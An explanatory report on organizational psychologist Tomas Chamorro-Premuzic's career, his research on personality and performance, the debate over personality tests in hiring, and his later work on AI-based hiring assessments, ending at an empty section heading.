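# Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic: his career, his research on talent, and how he came to write about AI

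## Who is Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, and where has he worked?

Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic is an organizational psychologist from Buenos Aires who has spent most of his career in London and New York. He is professor of business psychology at University College London (UCL) and, since November 2025, Chief Science Officer of Russell Reynolds Associates, a firm that advises companies on choosing and developing their top executives. He became known for his research on personality and intelligence, then ran a company that sells personality tests to employers. He later turned to artificial intelligence, both as a tool for judging job applicants and, in his book *I, Human*, as an influence on how people behave.

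Chamorro-Premuzic has a doctorate in psychology, not computer science, and his jobs have all involved measuring people or finding work for them. Editors and conference organisers nevertheless present him as an authority on AI. An interview in The Week, *Human expert augmented by AI is the best hiring formula* (2024), introduced him as an expert in the field and immediately cited a finding he often mentions, that AI can estimate people's personalities more accurately than they or their friends can. That finding explains much of his standing, because if software can infer character from data, someone who has spent twenty years working out how to measure character has expertise that an engineer may lack.

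He also has an unusually large audience for an academic psychologist. He writes for *Harvard Business Review*, *Forbes* and the *Guardian*, and his TED talk on why so many incompetent men become leaders reached people who don't read psychology journals. HR Magazine ranked him 13th among the most influential thinkers in human resources in 2021. He also speaks to technology audiences, and MIT Technology Review published a speaker profile, *Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic*, for one of its events.

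The posts that give him this authority also give him a commercial interest, since most of his employers and all of his own companies have sold assessments. Much of what circulates about his career comes from those companies or from agencies that hire him out as a speaker. They gain from making him look eminent, and the dates and titles they give often disagree. Documents that institutions issued at the time are more reliable, and they contradict the later biographies on several points.

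The rest of this report uses three terms from his field. Organizational psychology is the study of how people behave and perform at work, including how employers select and lead them. A psychometric test, such as a personality questionnaire or an intelligence test, is a standardised measure of a mental trait or ability. Predictive validity is how closely a score correlates with later performance.

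In his doctoral thesis, *Personality Traits and Intellectual Competence*, Chamorro-Premuzic (2003) adopted the psychologist Lee Cronbach's distinction between two kinds of psychometric test. Intelligence tests measure the best a person can do, using problems that have a right answer, such as 27 times 5 or the next number in a sequence. Personality questionnaires measure what a person usually does, based on how far they agree with statements such as "I enjoy going to parties". There is no correct reply to such a statement, so an applicant who badly wants a sales job can choose the one that sounds like a salesperson. Employers use both kinds of test, typically early in recruitment, according to *Psychometric tests*, a University of St Andrews guide for its students.

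An employer buys a test for its predictive validity, meaning how well its scores forecast performance at work. To measure this, a company could test a hundred applicants, hire them all without looking at the scores, and a year later compare the scores with their managers' ratings. A correlation of zero would mean the test was useless as a forecast, and 1 would mean it was perfect, which no test of people comes close to being. Chamorro-Premuzic granted on the opening page of his thesis that the predictive validity of IQ tests had "clearly justified their use", but he complained that their success had led people to neglect everything about a person other than ability.

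### Buenos Aires, UCL and Goldsmiths

He grew up in Villa Freud, a part of Buenos Aires nicknamed for the number of psychoanalysts who practise there. It is unclear where he took his first degree. *Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic*, a profile from the speaker agency Champions Speakers, starts its account of his education in 1999, with a master's degree and then a doctorate at UCL. *Dr. Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic*, the biography from his current employer, Russell Reynolds Associates, leaves out his degrees. Argentina would be the natural guess, since he grew up there and went abroad for graduate study, but no reliable source documents an undergraduate degree there.

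Chamorro-Premuzic submitted his doctoral thesis, which survives in full, from UCL's psychology department in January 2003. His supervisor was Adrian Furnham, a UCL psychologist who became his most frequent co-author. He thanked the British Council and Fundación Antorchas, an Argentine foundation, for funding him throughout his studies. The thesis reports ten studies of how personality relates to intelligence, academic performance and people's estimates of their own intelligence. When he submitted it, one study was already in print, journals had accepted three more, and another five were under review. That is unusually productive for a doctoral student, and he has kept up the pace since.

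His PhD is therefore from UCL. AcademicInfluence.com's *Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic* wrongly credits his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees to Goldsmiths, another college of the University of London.

He then worked at Goldsmiths, where he supervised doctoral students and co-directed the master's course in occupational psychology, the usual British name for much the same subject as organizational psychology. One of his students, who later returned to the college as a lecturer, recalls in a profile for The Conversation completing a PhD with him there in 2010. This casts doubt on the Champions Speakers timeline, which says he has been a professor at UCL since 2004. He may well have kept some connection with his old department, but he is unlikely to have held a UCL chair while running a course and supervising theses at Goldsmiths.

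Chamorro-Premuzic was professor of business psychology at UCL by January 2013. Goldsmiths' notice for a talk he gave that month, *Talent identification in the techno-sexual economy*, gives him that title and describes him as director of UCL's master's course in industrial-organisational and business psychology, which Russell Reynolds Associates credits him with founding. To introduce the talk, Goldsmiths linked to a blog post on "digital staffing" that *Harvard Business Review* had published the previous October. So his interest in how technology would change hiring was already public a decade before ChatGPT's release.

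His other university posts are more minor, and the biographies tend to inflate them. In 2013 Goldsmiths described him as a visiting professor at New York University (NYU) and a former teacher at the London School of Economics. Champions Speakers has since listed him as "Professor" at NYU from 2006. The agency also lists him as a visiting professor at Harvard from 2017, while Russell Reynolds Associates says only that he has lectured at Harvard Business School.

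Chamorro-Premuzic's position at Columbia University is the hardest to establish. ManpowerGroup (2018) called him a visiting professor there when it hired him, and other biographies list him as an adjunct. Russell Reynolds Associates now describes him as professor of business psychology at UCL and Columbia, without distinguishing the two posts. Visiting and adjunct professors normally teach at a university without holding a permanent chair. Unless Columbia has promoted him since 2018, "professor" is probably shorthand for his role there, and UCL is the only one of the two where his chair is firmly documented.

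### Hogan, ManpowerGroup and Russell Reynolds Associates

His first senior job in business was at Hogan Assessment Systems, an American firm founded by the psychologist Robert Hogan. It sells personality tests to employers, who use them to choose staff and coach managers. Goldsmiths had already listed the firm among Chamorro-Premuzic's consulting clients, along with JP Morgan, Unilever, the British Army and the BBC. On 17 January 2013, the company announced in *Dr. Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic Joins Hogan as VP of Research and Innovation* that it had hired him to direct research on new products. He kept his chair at UCL, and he has combined a university post with a corporate one ever since.

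He later became Hogan's chief executive, in 2014 according to some biographies and in February 2015 according to others. Hogan introduced him as a vice president in its publications in January 2013. Hogan Assessments' *Hogan CEO Honored at SIOP Conference*, about a prize he received in April 2015, uses the new title. The later date fits slightly better with accounts that he spent two years as vice president first, but the company's own publications establish only that he was chief executive by spring 2015.

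The prize was the Raymond A. Katzell Award of the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), the field's American professional body. SIOP gives it to a member whose work on a social or workplace problem has shown the general public why the field matters, so it honours him partly as a communicator. His earlier awards were for research. He won the early career award of the International Society for the Study of Individual Differences and the American Psychological Association's Daniel E. Berlyne Award for outstanding research by a junior scholar. He is also a Fellow of SIOP.

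Chamorro-Premuzic resigned from Hogan at the start of 2018, and his last day was 28 February. The company announced his successor, Scott Gregory, on 29 January. Chief Learning Officer's *Hogan Assessments Names New CEO* (2018) reported both the resignation and Chamorro-Premuzic's next job. The parting seems to have been friendly, at least in public. In Hogan Assessments' *Scott Gregory Named New Hogan CEO*, Robert Hogan called Chamorro-Premuzic a close friend and said he expected to work with him on future research.

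The next day, 1 March 2018, he started as Chief Talent Scientist at ManpowerGroup, a Milwaukee staffing company that employers pay to find, assess and manage workers, many of them temporary. At the time, ManpowerGroup said it had more than 400,000 clients and connected over three million people to work across 80 countries and territories. It hired him to lead a new Assessment Center of Excellence, which was to support MyPath, a scheme that offered the workers it placed training, advice about their strengths, and a route into growing industries. Mara Swan, the executive who announced the appointment, wanted data that would help workers learn new skills and help companies "predict performance".

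Employers and workers are different customers, and a test can serve one better than the other. A worker benefits from learning through a questionnaire that she is well suited to a growing trade, but not if an employer uses the same score to turn her down. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce Foundation's *Dr. Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic* describes his job with an emphasis on value for "clients and candidates" together, as the assessment industry generally prefers to see it.

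ManpowerGroup made him Chief Innovation Officer, probably in or before 2021. Champions Speakers dates that title to 2018, but the company's own announcement rules it out as his starting position. HR Magazine used the title in his entry for its 2021 ranking. An undated event page headed *Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic* lists the same number of books as that entry but calls him Chief Talent Scientist. The page may be older than the entry, or the event's organisers may have copied an old biography.

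On 10 November 2025 Russell Reynolds Associates (2025) announced that he was joining from ManpowerGroup as its first Chief Science Officer, so profiles that still place him at ManpowerGroup are out of date. Russell Reynolds has more than 500 consultants in 47 offices. Boards hire it to find and assess candidates for the most senior jobs, to plan who should succeed a chief executive, and to advise on how the board itself works. The move took him from a company that deals with millions of mostly ordinary jobs to one that deals with a small number of very well-paid ones.

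He is responsible for research and development, the firm's data strategy, and its Center for Leadership Insight, which studies what is changing the work of leaders, including generative AI. According to the announcement, Harpreet Khurana, the Chief Technology and Data Officer, runs the technology, while Chamorro-Premuzic looks after the "content and process aspects" of the data strategy. So he has a say in what the firm should measure about a leader and how, while someone else builds the systems. This role matches his training and fairly describes his relation to AI in general.

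He also had ties to Russell Reynolds Associates before it hired him. While running Hogan, he had helped create Leadership Span, the leadership model that the firm uses as its own and was already selling when he joined.

### The companies he co-founded

Alongside these posts, he has helped start several businesses. The earliest with a firm date is Meta Profiling, which was incorporated on 5 April 2012, according to the British company register (Companies House, *Company Overview for META PROFILING LTD (08021607)*). The company's *About us* page names two co-founders, Chamorro-Premuzic and Gorkan Ahmetoglu, a business psychologist who worked at Goldsmiths and later moved to UCL. The company specialises in entrepreneurial talent and offers employers tools to identify the staff and managers most likely to start new things. The "Meta" in its name is presumably an acronym, since his list of publications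 includes a questionnaire called the Measure of Entrepreneurial Tendencies and Abilities.

Deeper Signals is the larger venture and the one closest to his present interests. Its team page lists four founders: chief executive Reece Akhtar, Uri Ort, Dave Winsborough and Chamorro-Premuzic. The company lists him first on its scientific team, where he remained after Russell Reynolds Associates hired him.

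Sources disagree by about three years on when the four of them founded Deeper Signals. Craft's *Deeper Signals*, an entry in a company directory, gives 2017, Champions Speakers gives 2018, and other biographies give 2019. In *Why do soft skills matter more than ever?*, a podcast interview for A Better HR Business, Akhtar recalled that "we started in a bedroom during COVID", which would make it 2020 at the earliest. The company's team page gives no year. The founders may have registered the business some time before they had much of a product, and Akhtar may have been remembering the later stage. That would reconcile the dates, but nobody has documented it.

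In *Modern talent assessments*, Deeper Signals offers employers short online tests of personality, values, cognitive ability and "soft skills" such as communication and teamwork. Each test takes five to seven minutes, compared with about twenty for what the company considers a typical test. The personality test is based on the standard five-trait model that Chamorro-Premuzic had used in his thesis. An AI assistant named Sola turns the scores into written advice for managers and employees. The company says it has built in limits to stop Sola from making employment decisions.

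Deeper Signals' claims about its results deserve some caution. Its tests may be good, but the percentages it publishes don't show that. The company reports more than 500,000 people assessed, a 15% improvement in identifying top talent, a 16% reduction in staff turnover and, in its sales material, a 25% increase in performance. It does not explain beside these figures what it compared with what, or over how long. On a single page it cites both "50+ studies" and "35+ validation studies" in support of its tests. The two numbers may count different things, but a buyer cannot tell. The company also leaves predictive validity out of its headline numbers, although an organizational psychologist would ask first for this correlation between test scores and later performance.

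Russell Reynolds Associates describes the third company, MyTrudy, as a psychometric assessment platform for job seekers and names him as a co-founder. The firm gives no launch date or product details.

Biographies from around the time he joined ManpowerGroup include a fourth name, BrazenX, and describe him as its co-founder and chief executive. Connect Speakers Bureau's *Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic*, another agency's profile, lists BrazenX among his past positions and Deeper Signals and Metaprofiling among his current ones. This suggests that BrazenX was a separate venture, not an earlier name for any of the others, and that he had left it or it had closed by the time he was Chief Innovation Officer at ManpowerGroup. Russell Reynolds Associates does not mention it.

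## What did he find about personality and performance, and what do his books on talent argue?

Chamorro-Premuzic's companies sell tests on the premise that personality predicts performance. In his own research, personality predicted students' results well enough to be useful across a large group, but not well enough to reliably predict how any one student would do.

Most of this research uses the Big Five, the standard model of personality. Its traits are Openness (curiosity and imagination), Conscientiousness (diligence and self-control), Extraversion (sociability and energy), Agreeableness (modesty and consideration for others) and Neuroticism (a tendency to anxiety and low mood). Psychologists call people who score low on Neuroticism emotionally stable. A questionnaire gives each person a score on all five traits rather than assigning them a type.

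Researchers usually report the strength of a forecast as variance explained. This is the share of the differences between people in an outcome that a set of predictors accounts for statistically, whether or not the predictors cause the outcome. With a single predictor, it is the square of the correlation, so a correlation of 0.5 explains 25% of the variance and a correlation of 0.3 explains 9%.

### Intelligence, tested and self-assessed

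In four of the ten studies in his doctoral thesis, Chamorro-Premuzic compared students' Big Five personality scores with both their results on intelligence tests and their own estimates of their intelligence. Personality had almost nothing to do with the test results. Of 30 correlations between a trait and a test, two were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce one or two.

Students also estimated their own intelligence by placing themselves on a bell curve, and nine of the 20 correlations between these estimates and personality were significant. Emotionally stable students, less agreeable students and men rated themselves higher. The estimates correlated at about 0.30 with real test scores, in line with earlier research, so the students had some idea of how intelligent they were.

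He proposed that self-assessment might link personality to test performance. An anxious person who believes she isn't clever would grow more anxious during the test and do worse, which would confirm the belief. This explanation is plausible, but the studies were correlational, so they could not show that it was right. People who have always done well on tests may have learned to rate themselves highly.

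He also acknowledged that each of the four studies had fewer than 200 participants, all from a competitive university, and measured self-assessed intelligence with a single question. When everyone in a sample is bright, the small differences between them weaken correlations, so the links could be stronger in the general population.

He then studied academic results. The thesis's abstract reports that personality, "notably Conscientiousness and Psychoticism", predicted them even after he accounted for intelligence. The thesis doesn't support this for Conscientiousness, because only one of its studies of academic results included an intelligence test, and that study didn't measure the Big Five, which include Conscientiousness. It used an older model by the psychologist Hans Eysenck, whose three traits are Extraversion, Neuroticism and Psychoticism. Despite its name, Psychoticism covers carelessness,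 rule-breaking and lack of sympathy, and it overlaps with low Conscientiousness.

That study collected questionnaires from 901 pupils at seven secondary schools in Buckinghamshire, with complete data for about 650. Intelligence strongly predicted their results in national tests at 14, and those results predicted their GCSE grades at 16. Personality had much smaller effects. Extraverts did somewhat worse at 14, and pupils high in Psychoticism did somewhat worse at 16.

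Chamorro-Premuzic and Furnham later published better evidence on Conscientiousness in *Personality, intelligence and approaches to learning as predictors of academic performance* (2008). They gave new university students a Big Five questionnaire, two ability tests and a questionnaire about how they studied. A year later the students sat six essay exams. Ability, study approaches and two personality traits, Openness and Conscientiousness, together explained 40% of the variance in their marks.

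In *Personality and Intelligence Predict Arts and Science School Results*, Furnham, Rinaldelli-Tabaton and Chamorro-Premuzic studied 80 British pupils. Intelligence accounted for 10% of the variance in grades, and Conscientiousness and Openness accounted for a further 13%. The sample was small, but this is the result Chamorro-Premuzic had claimed too early in his thesis abstract.

Conscientiousness does not help with everything. In one of the thesis's two studies of artistic judgement, 102 psychology students had to pick the better design from sets of slides. Intelligence explained 12% of the variance in their scores and personality another 15%, and the less conscientious students did better. An employer who assumes that high Conscientiousness is always good could choose the wrong people for a job that requires taste.

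### The 2003 exam study

Chamorro-Premuzic and Furnham (2003) published his best-documented study of academic results, the seventh in his thesis, as *Personality Traits and Academic Examination Performance*. They matched archived personality scores with the exam results of 247 UCL undergraduates, 179 women and 68 men. The students filled in a 240-item Big Five questionnaire in their first month and sat written exams over the three years of their degree. Two examiners marked each essay paper without knowing whose it was. The average mark was 62 out of 100, and a first-class mark began at 70.

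Conscientiousness had the strongest correlation with overall marks, at 0.36, and the correlation rose from 0.25 in the first year to 0.39 in the third. Neuroticism (−0.16) and Extraversion (−0.11) had weak negative correlations, while Agreeableness and Openness had almost none. Together the five traits explained 15% of the variance in marks, or 13% after adjusting for the number of predictors, and Conscientiousness alone accounted for nearly all of that.

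The questionnaire also splits each trait into six narrower ones. Marks correlated most strongly with dutifulness (0.38) and striving for achievement (0.35), and negatively with anxiety (−0.29) and a liking for constant activity (−0.24). Three of the 30 narrow traits, dutifulness, achievement striving and activity, together explained more than 28% of the variance in marks. (The paper's abstract lists self-discipline instead of dutifulness, which its results contradict.) This figure is less reliable than the 15%, because the researchers chose the three traits after seeing which ones predicted marks and did not test them on a new group of students.

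The archive held no intelligence scores, so the study could not compare personality with ability. The department accepted one applicant in 12, mostly on school grades, and its students probably differed less in intelligence than in diligence. In such a group, diligence can explain more of the difference in performance. Chamorro-Premuzic and Furnham themselves asked whether personality matters only among people of similar intelligence.

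In the same year they published two smaller studies of university students. In *Personality predicts academic performance*, Chamorro-Premuzic and Furnham (2003) found that personality explained more than 10% of the variance in final marks in one sample and nearly 17% in the other, beyond what other academic measures explained. They concluded that universities should consider personality tests when selecting students. This was a bold recommendation, because the samples had only 70 and 75 students, all of whom had already been admitted.

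### What 15% means for one person

The square root of 0.15 is about 0.39. This is the multiple correlation, meaning the correlation between the marks that the five traits predict and the marks that students get. It leads to a more concrete figure. If both sets of marks follow a normal distribution, the probability that a student predicted to be above average really is above average is

1/2 + arcsin(0.39)/π ≈ 0.63.

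So of every 100 students whom the questionnaire marks out as above average, about 63 would be. Tossing a coin would get 50 right.

The test also narrows the uncertainty about a student's mark only slightly. Marks had a standard deviation of 6.3, and the errors in the test's predictions have a standard deviation of 5.8. A student predicted to get the average mark of 62 has a 95% chance of getting between about 51 and a comfortable first of about 74.

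Getting 63 forecasts in 100 right instead of 50 is a real gain for an institution that chooses among thousands of applicants, and the questionnaire takes only 40 minutes. But a forecast is weak evidence about any one applicant. An institution that turned away every student with a below-average forecast would be wrong about 37 in 100 of them, and the scores wouldn't show which ones. It is reasonable to use such a test to adjust a decision slightly when there is other evidence, but not to decide on the test alone.

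### The dispute over personality tests in hiring

Unlike job applicants, the UCL students had no reason to lie, since their places didn't depend on their answers. Job performance is also harder to grade than an essay. Whether personality tests predict performance at work is therefore a separate question, which organizational psychologists have argued about since the 1960s.

The best-known attack on personality tests in hiring came from a panel of five former editors of the field's two main journals for such research, who had between them handled more than 7,000 manuscripts. *Reconsidering the Use of Personality Tests in Personnel Selection Contexts* (Morgeson, Campion and colleagues, 2007) sets out their views. The panel had met to discuss faking, but most of its members came to think that the tests' very low predictive validity was a bigger problem.

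Kevin Murphy, one of the editors, recalled a talk by Murray Barrick, whose research had helped to revive personality testing in the 1990s. Barrick had said that the Big Five together, with the most optimistic statistical corrections, might explain about 15% of the variance in job performance. Murphy thought even that was too high, and pointed out that it left 85% unexplained. The exam study also produced a figure of 15%, but that was the result measured in one group of students, while Barrick's figure was an upper limit.

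Another editor, Neal Schmitt, observed that psychologists' opinion of personality tests had changed much more than the evidence. A 1965 review had put the tests' average validity at 0.09, and psychologists had largely given up on them. In 1991 the best figure for any Big Five trait was 0.13 before corrections, and psychologists started using the tests again. In Michael Campion's survey of published meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, the median uncorrected validity was 0.10 for personality tests and 0.20 for intelligence tests.

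Deniz Ones and three colleagues replied the same year. They argued that judging the tests one trait at a time is misleading, because employers can combine traits, and that personality adds information that intelligence tests miss. They also read the meta-analyses as showing that faking did not ruin the results. In a rejoinder, *Are We Getting Fooled Again*, the critics said they objected to using the tests to select staff, not to all research on personality. Chamorro-Premuzic's findings about students could therefore stand even if his critics were right about hiring.

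Much of the quarrel was over the corrections. If a company hires only people with high test scores, its staff will have similar scores, and the correlation between scores and performance will look weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, found that the usual adjustment was often far too large. The adjustment came from studies of applicants, but researchers had also applied it to studies of existing staff, whom companies had mostly hired by other means. About 80% of the studies were of existing staff.

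In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared their revised figures with those of an influential 1998 review. The last column below shows each revised figure converted in the same way as the exam result.

| Method | 1998 validity | Revised validity | Of 100 people predicted to be above average, how many would be |
|---|---|---|---|
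| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64 |
| Intelligence test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60 |
| Conscientiousness, with questions about work | none given | 0.25 | 58 |
| Conscientiousness, general | 0.31 | 0.21 | 57 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56 |
| Extraversion | none given | 0.11 | 54 |
| Agreeableness | none given | 0.10 | 53 |
| Emotional stability | none given | 0.09 | 53 |
| Openness | none given | 0.06 | 52 |

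Sackett and colleagues also report a later estimate of only 0.23 for intelligence tests, which would put the tests about level with Conscientiousness. Some specialists object that the revision mostly removes the old correction without adding a better one, so the true values may be somewhat higher.

On these figures, the critics were right about most single traits, which predict performance little better than chance. Conscientiousness is the exception, and it does better when the questions are about behaviour at work. Combining methods also helps a great deal. Sackett and colleagues tried combinations of five common methods, and the average validity across all of them fell only from 0.51 to 0.47 under the new figures.

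Personality tests also have the advantage of a smaller racial gap in scores. White applicants in the United States score on average 0.79 standard deviations higher than Black applicants on intelligence tests, but the two groups score almost the same on Conscientiousness. An employer who wants both good performance and a diverse workforce can reasonably give some weight to a weaker predictor that doesn't put one group at a disadvantage.

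### The case against intuition

Chamorro-Premuzic turned this kind of research into advice in his popular books. In *The Talent Delusion* (2017), he urges employers to choose people by data instead of intuition. He was still running Hogan, which sold the remedy he recommended. The book draws on academic research into interviews, job satisfaction and behaviour at work, and its publisher, Hachette, presents it as connecting the science of talent with what companies do.

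Helga Drummond, a professor of decision sciences at the University of Liverpool, reviewed *The Talent Delusion* for *Times Higher Education*. Drummond (2017) called it well researched and a useful primer for people who work in human resources. In her summary, Chamorro-Premuzic argues that talented people are worth about five times as much as inept ones, that organisations are bad at telling them apart, and that psychometric tests are the solution.

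Her main complaint was that the book reports that most people who start businesses fail, but has little on how the successful ones recognise and develop their own talent. Her example was Ken Morrison, who built a supermarket chain through close attention to detail and then came close to disaster when he took over a rival, Safeway. A single measure of talent will miss that someone can be gifted at one stage of a career and out of his depth at the next.

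The revised validity figures support the book's case for structured methods over gut feeling more clearly than its case for personality tests over interviewers. Structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same planned questions, predict performance far better than unstructured ones. But unstructured interviews, which the book warns against, predict performance about as well as a general measure of Conscientiousness does. In the 1998 figures, which were standard when he wrote the book, they predicted it rather better than Conscientiousness did.

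Drummond also highlighted the book's formula that talent equals success minus effort, and took from it the advice to concentrate on whatever comes easily. That advice fits poorly with his own research. In the exam study, dutiful and striving students did best, largely because of their effort. The formula can still work as a definition of talent, since it deliberately excludes effort, but as advice to someone who wants to succeed, it leaves out the best predictor he had found.

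### Confidence and authenticity

*Why Do So Many Incompetent Men Become Leaders?* (2019) grew out of his 2013 article in *Harvard Business Review*. It argues that people who choose leaders mistake confidence for competence and are impressed by charm and self-regard. Because men tend to be more overconfident than women, too many incompetent men get the job. He draws on research into narcissism, overconfidence and the performance of male and female leaders. He recommends raising the standard for men instead of telling women to copy men's self-assurance.

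His thesis looks like an early source for this argument, although this is an inference. In it, he found that men and less agreeable people gave higher estimates of their own intelligence, and that such estimates were only a rough guide to test scores. The exam study also fits, because competence, one of the questionnaire's 30 narrow traits, reflects how capable people feel and had a correlation of 0.00 with marks.

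The early research also complicates the argument, because the correlation of 0.30 between self-estimates and test scores, though weak, means that confidence was somewhat related to ability. The book's explanation for the shortage of women leaders is also hard to separate from others, such as outright discrimination or the unequal burden of childcare. Men and women differ only modestly in narcissism on average, and the two groups overlap heavily. Overconfidence may well help some bad leaders rise without explaining most of the shortage.

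In *Don't Be Yourself* (2025), Chamorro-Premuzic argues against the advice to be authentic at work. He says people get on better when they adapt to the situation, pay attention to how others see them and restrain some of their impulses. He draws on research into impression management, which is how people control the way they come across, and emotional intelligence (EQ), the ability to recognise and manage one's own emotions and those of others. He also argues that powerful people can be themselves without the consequences their subordinates would face.

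The book's case against authenticity is strongest if being authentic means saying whatever comes to mind, which few people would defend. Psychologists who study authenticity usually mean something milder, a sense of acting in line with one's values, and they have found that people who feel this way tend to report greater well-being. Someone can be tactful with a difficult client and still be authentic in that sense.

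The argument also applies to personality tests, since an applicant who tailors answers to what the employer wants is doing roughly what the book recommends. If managing impressions is a useful skill at work, some of what critics call faking may reflect that skill. This could help to explain why findings differ on whether faking harms validity. In Campion's survey of the research, eight studies found that it did and ten found that it did not.

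## How did he move from personality tests to AI in hiring?

Applicants who fill in a personality questionnaire describe themselves, and because they want the job, they have a reason to present themselves favourably. Chamorro-Premuzic came to AI through the idea that employers could look at behaviour instead. Software can infer people's traits from the data they leave online and at work, such as posts, clicks, voice recordings and video.

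His blog post on digital staffing came out in 2012, before he joined Hogan. When Goldsmiths advertised his talk in January 2013, it also linked to a newer post for *Harvard Business Review*, "The Future of You".

Three years later, he set out the idea at length in *New Talent Signals* (Chamorro-Premuzic, Winsborough and colleagues, 2016), which reviewed the new tools and matched them with older ones. "The datification of talent is upon us," he and his colleagues wrote, and in 2017 he titled another article *The datafication of talent*. He was still cautious. In an article on Hogan Assessments' website in January 2017, he complained that nobody had rigorously scrutinised most of the new technology.

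He soon sounded more confident. In *New Ways to Gauge Talent and Potential*, an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, he and the industry analyst Josh Bersin argued that games, digital interviews and data mining were making selection "more precise and less biased". In 2022 Leutner, Akhtar and Chamorro-Premuzic published a book on these methods, *The Future of Recruitment*.

He had a commercial interest throughout but has disclosed it unevenly. In *New Talent Signals*, three of the four authors listed Hogan as an affiliation. They called test publishers "arms merchants in the war for talent" and said they supplied such weapons themselves. The book's author note also describes his commercial work. But in an article on digital footprints, Leutner and colleagues introduced Akhtar as a co-founder of Deeper Signals and Chamorro-Premuzic, another of its founders, only as a professor.

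### How software turns behaviour into a score

The games company pymetrics is a good example of these systems because outside researchers have studied its data. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. Applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure things like appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism, and the software records in detail how they play. For each client, pymetrics trains a model on at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role and on random profiles from its database. The model learns which patterns of play distinguish the employees from the other profiles.

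A new applicant then gets a score between 0 and 1. In the company's standard analysis, a score above 0.5 counts as a recommendation. On average, the models recommended against 41.8% of applications, and employers usually reject those applicants without further review.

A model trained this way finds people who resemble the current staff, and they may not be the people who would do the job best. The results depend heavily on which employees the client picks as examples. Developers can train a model on performance ratings instead, but these mostly come from supervisors, and Chamorro-Premuzic and his co-authors considered them noisy and unsatisfactory.

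Another option is to train the model to reproduce scores on a personality test. This adds a second source of error. Suppose that a model's estimates of Conscientiousness correlate at 0.5 with questionnaire scores, and that questionnaire scores correlate at 0.21 with job performance, the revised figure for a general measure. If the traces say nothing else about performance, the model's predictive validity is only

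0.5 × 0.21 ≈ 0.11.

Of 100 people whom such a model predicted to be above average, about 53 would be.

The developer must also test the model on people it was not trained on. With hundreds of details about each person and only 50 employees, some patterns will appear by chance. (The 28% figure in the exam study has the same weakness.) Ideally the developer would score new applicants, hide the scores from the employer and compare them with performance a year later. This is slow and expensive, and a firm already selling the product has little reason to do it.

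Even a model that passes can stop working. *New Talent Signals* gives the example of curly fries. Researchers had found that liking them on Facebook was one of the strongest signs of a high IQ score. Newspapers reported this and more people clicked "like", which presumably made it a weaker sign of intelligence. According to the article, a learning algorithm can correct itself as the signal fades, but it needs fresh data on who is intelligent or good at the job to do so.

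A model can be biased even when it isn't given an applicant's race or sex. One method in the article compares applicants' voices with those of a firm's high performers and rejects applicants whose voices don't match. It could easily penalise an accent that none of those performers has. Traces also reveal more than the employer asked about, and Chamorro-Premuzic and his co-authors thought the new tools "extremely likely" to identify ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation.

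They also conceded that people may consent without understanding what they have agreed to, or may not know that anyone is collecting their data. Even informed applicants can't easily refuse if they need the job. Pymetrics keeps the results of 12 of the games and uses them again if the person applies to another client within 330 days, so one poor performance can affect applications to several employers.

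### Old methods and new ones

*New Talent Signals* argues that most of the new tools are technologically enhanced versions of established ones. The table shows which established method the paper pairs with each newer one, and the evidence it offers for the newer one.

| Older method | Digital counterpart | Evidence for the newer method |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Recorded video interview, voice analysis | Adding structure makes interviews more valid; nothing on whether voice analysis predicts performance |
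| Work history, supervisors' ratings | Data from the employer's own systems | Badges that tracked who talked to whom predicted how well teams did |
| Intelligence test, situational test, questionnaire | Games | Mostly companies' claims; one picture-based test was about as valid as other questionnaires |
| Personality questionnaire | Analysis of social media | Studies linking "likes" and choice of words to test scores |
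| CV, references | LinkedIn | Recruiters judge profiles mostly by intuition |
| Ratings from colleagues | Crowdsourced reviews, such as Glassdoor's | A description of what employers could do with them |

The best evidence concerns language. Neurotic bloggers use words like "awful" and "depressing", while extraverts write about bars and drinks. But these studies predict personality. The article has less evidence on what employers want to predict, which is how people will do at work, and some of that evidence comes from vendors. Evolv, a data company, reported that applicants who used Firefox or Chrome stayed longer and performed better than those who used Internet Explorer or Safari, perhaps because installing a browser takes initiative. The difference may equally reflect age, income or the kind of computer someone owns.

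Chamorro-Premuzic and his co-authors acknowledged that the new tools had not yet matched the validity of the old ones, that a good game-based test costs much more to build than a questionnaire, and that privacy and discrimination law might limit what employers could use. They hoped that many weak signals would add up to a strong one, but said nobody knew whether they would. If a person's playlists, posts and browser all reflect the same trait, the third adds little information to the first two.

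The journal published several commentaries alongside the article. In the harshest, *Are We on the Same Wavelength?*, Allan Church of PepsiCo and Rob Silzer, a consultant, objected that pairing each new tool with a validated method in effect endorsed the tool. They thought psychologists should start from the employer's problem, then find a theory of what the job needs, and only then choose a technology. They also asked what tracking people's emails and meetings would do to morale and management, a question the article hardly discusses. They called the curly fries finding "values-free analytics" and said it would become useless to an employer as soon as staff heard about it.

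It is a little unfair to accuse the article of endorsing the tools, since it says they are "bright, shiny objects" until someone shows that they add to the old methods. But Church and Silzer were right about the pairings. Decades of research support structured interviews, but that research doesn't validate a voice-analysis product just because it is another way to interview people.

Adler and Boyce (2016), in *In Defense of Practical Theory*, replied with the psychologist Kurt Lewin's remark that nothing is as practical as a good theory. The article they were answering is inconsistent about theory. It says that understanding behaviour matters as much as predicting it, but on the next page it says that its authors are "not at all worried" that the new tools ignore personality theory. The practical case for theory is strong here because an employer who doesn't know why a signal works can't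 tell when it will stop working.

Other commentators were milder. Horn, Kaminsky and Behrend, in *Don't Forget To Properly Use Your Signal*, rejected the choice in the article's subtitle between "shiny new objects" and "a brave new world". Lievens and Van Iddekinge, in *Reducing the Noise From Scraping Social Media Content*, wanted research into when each method works best.

### Are algorithms fairer than interviewers?

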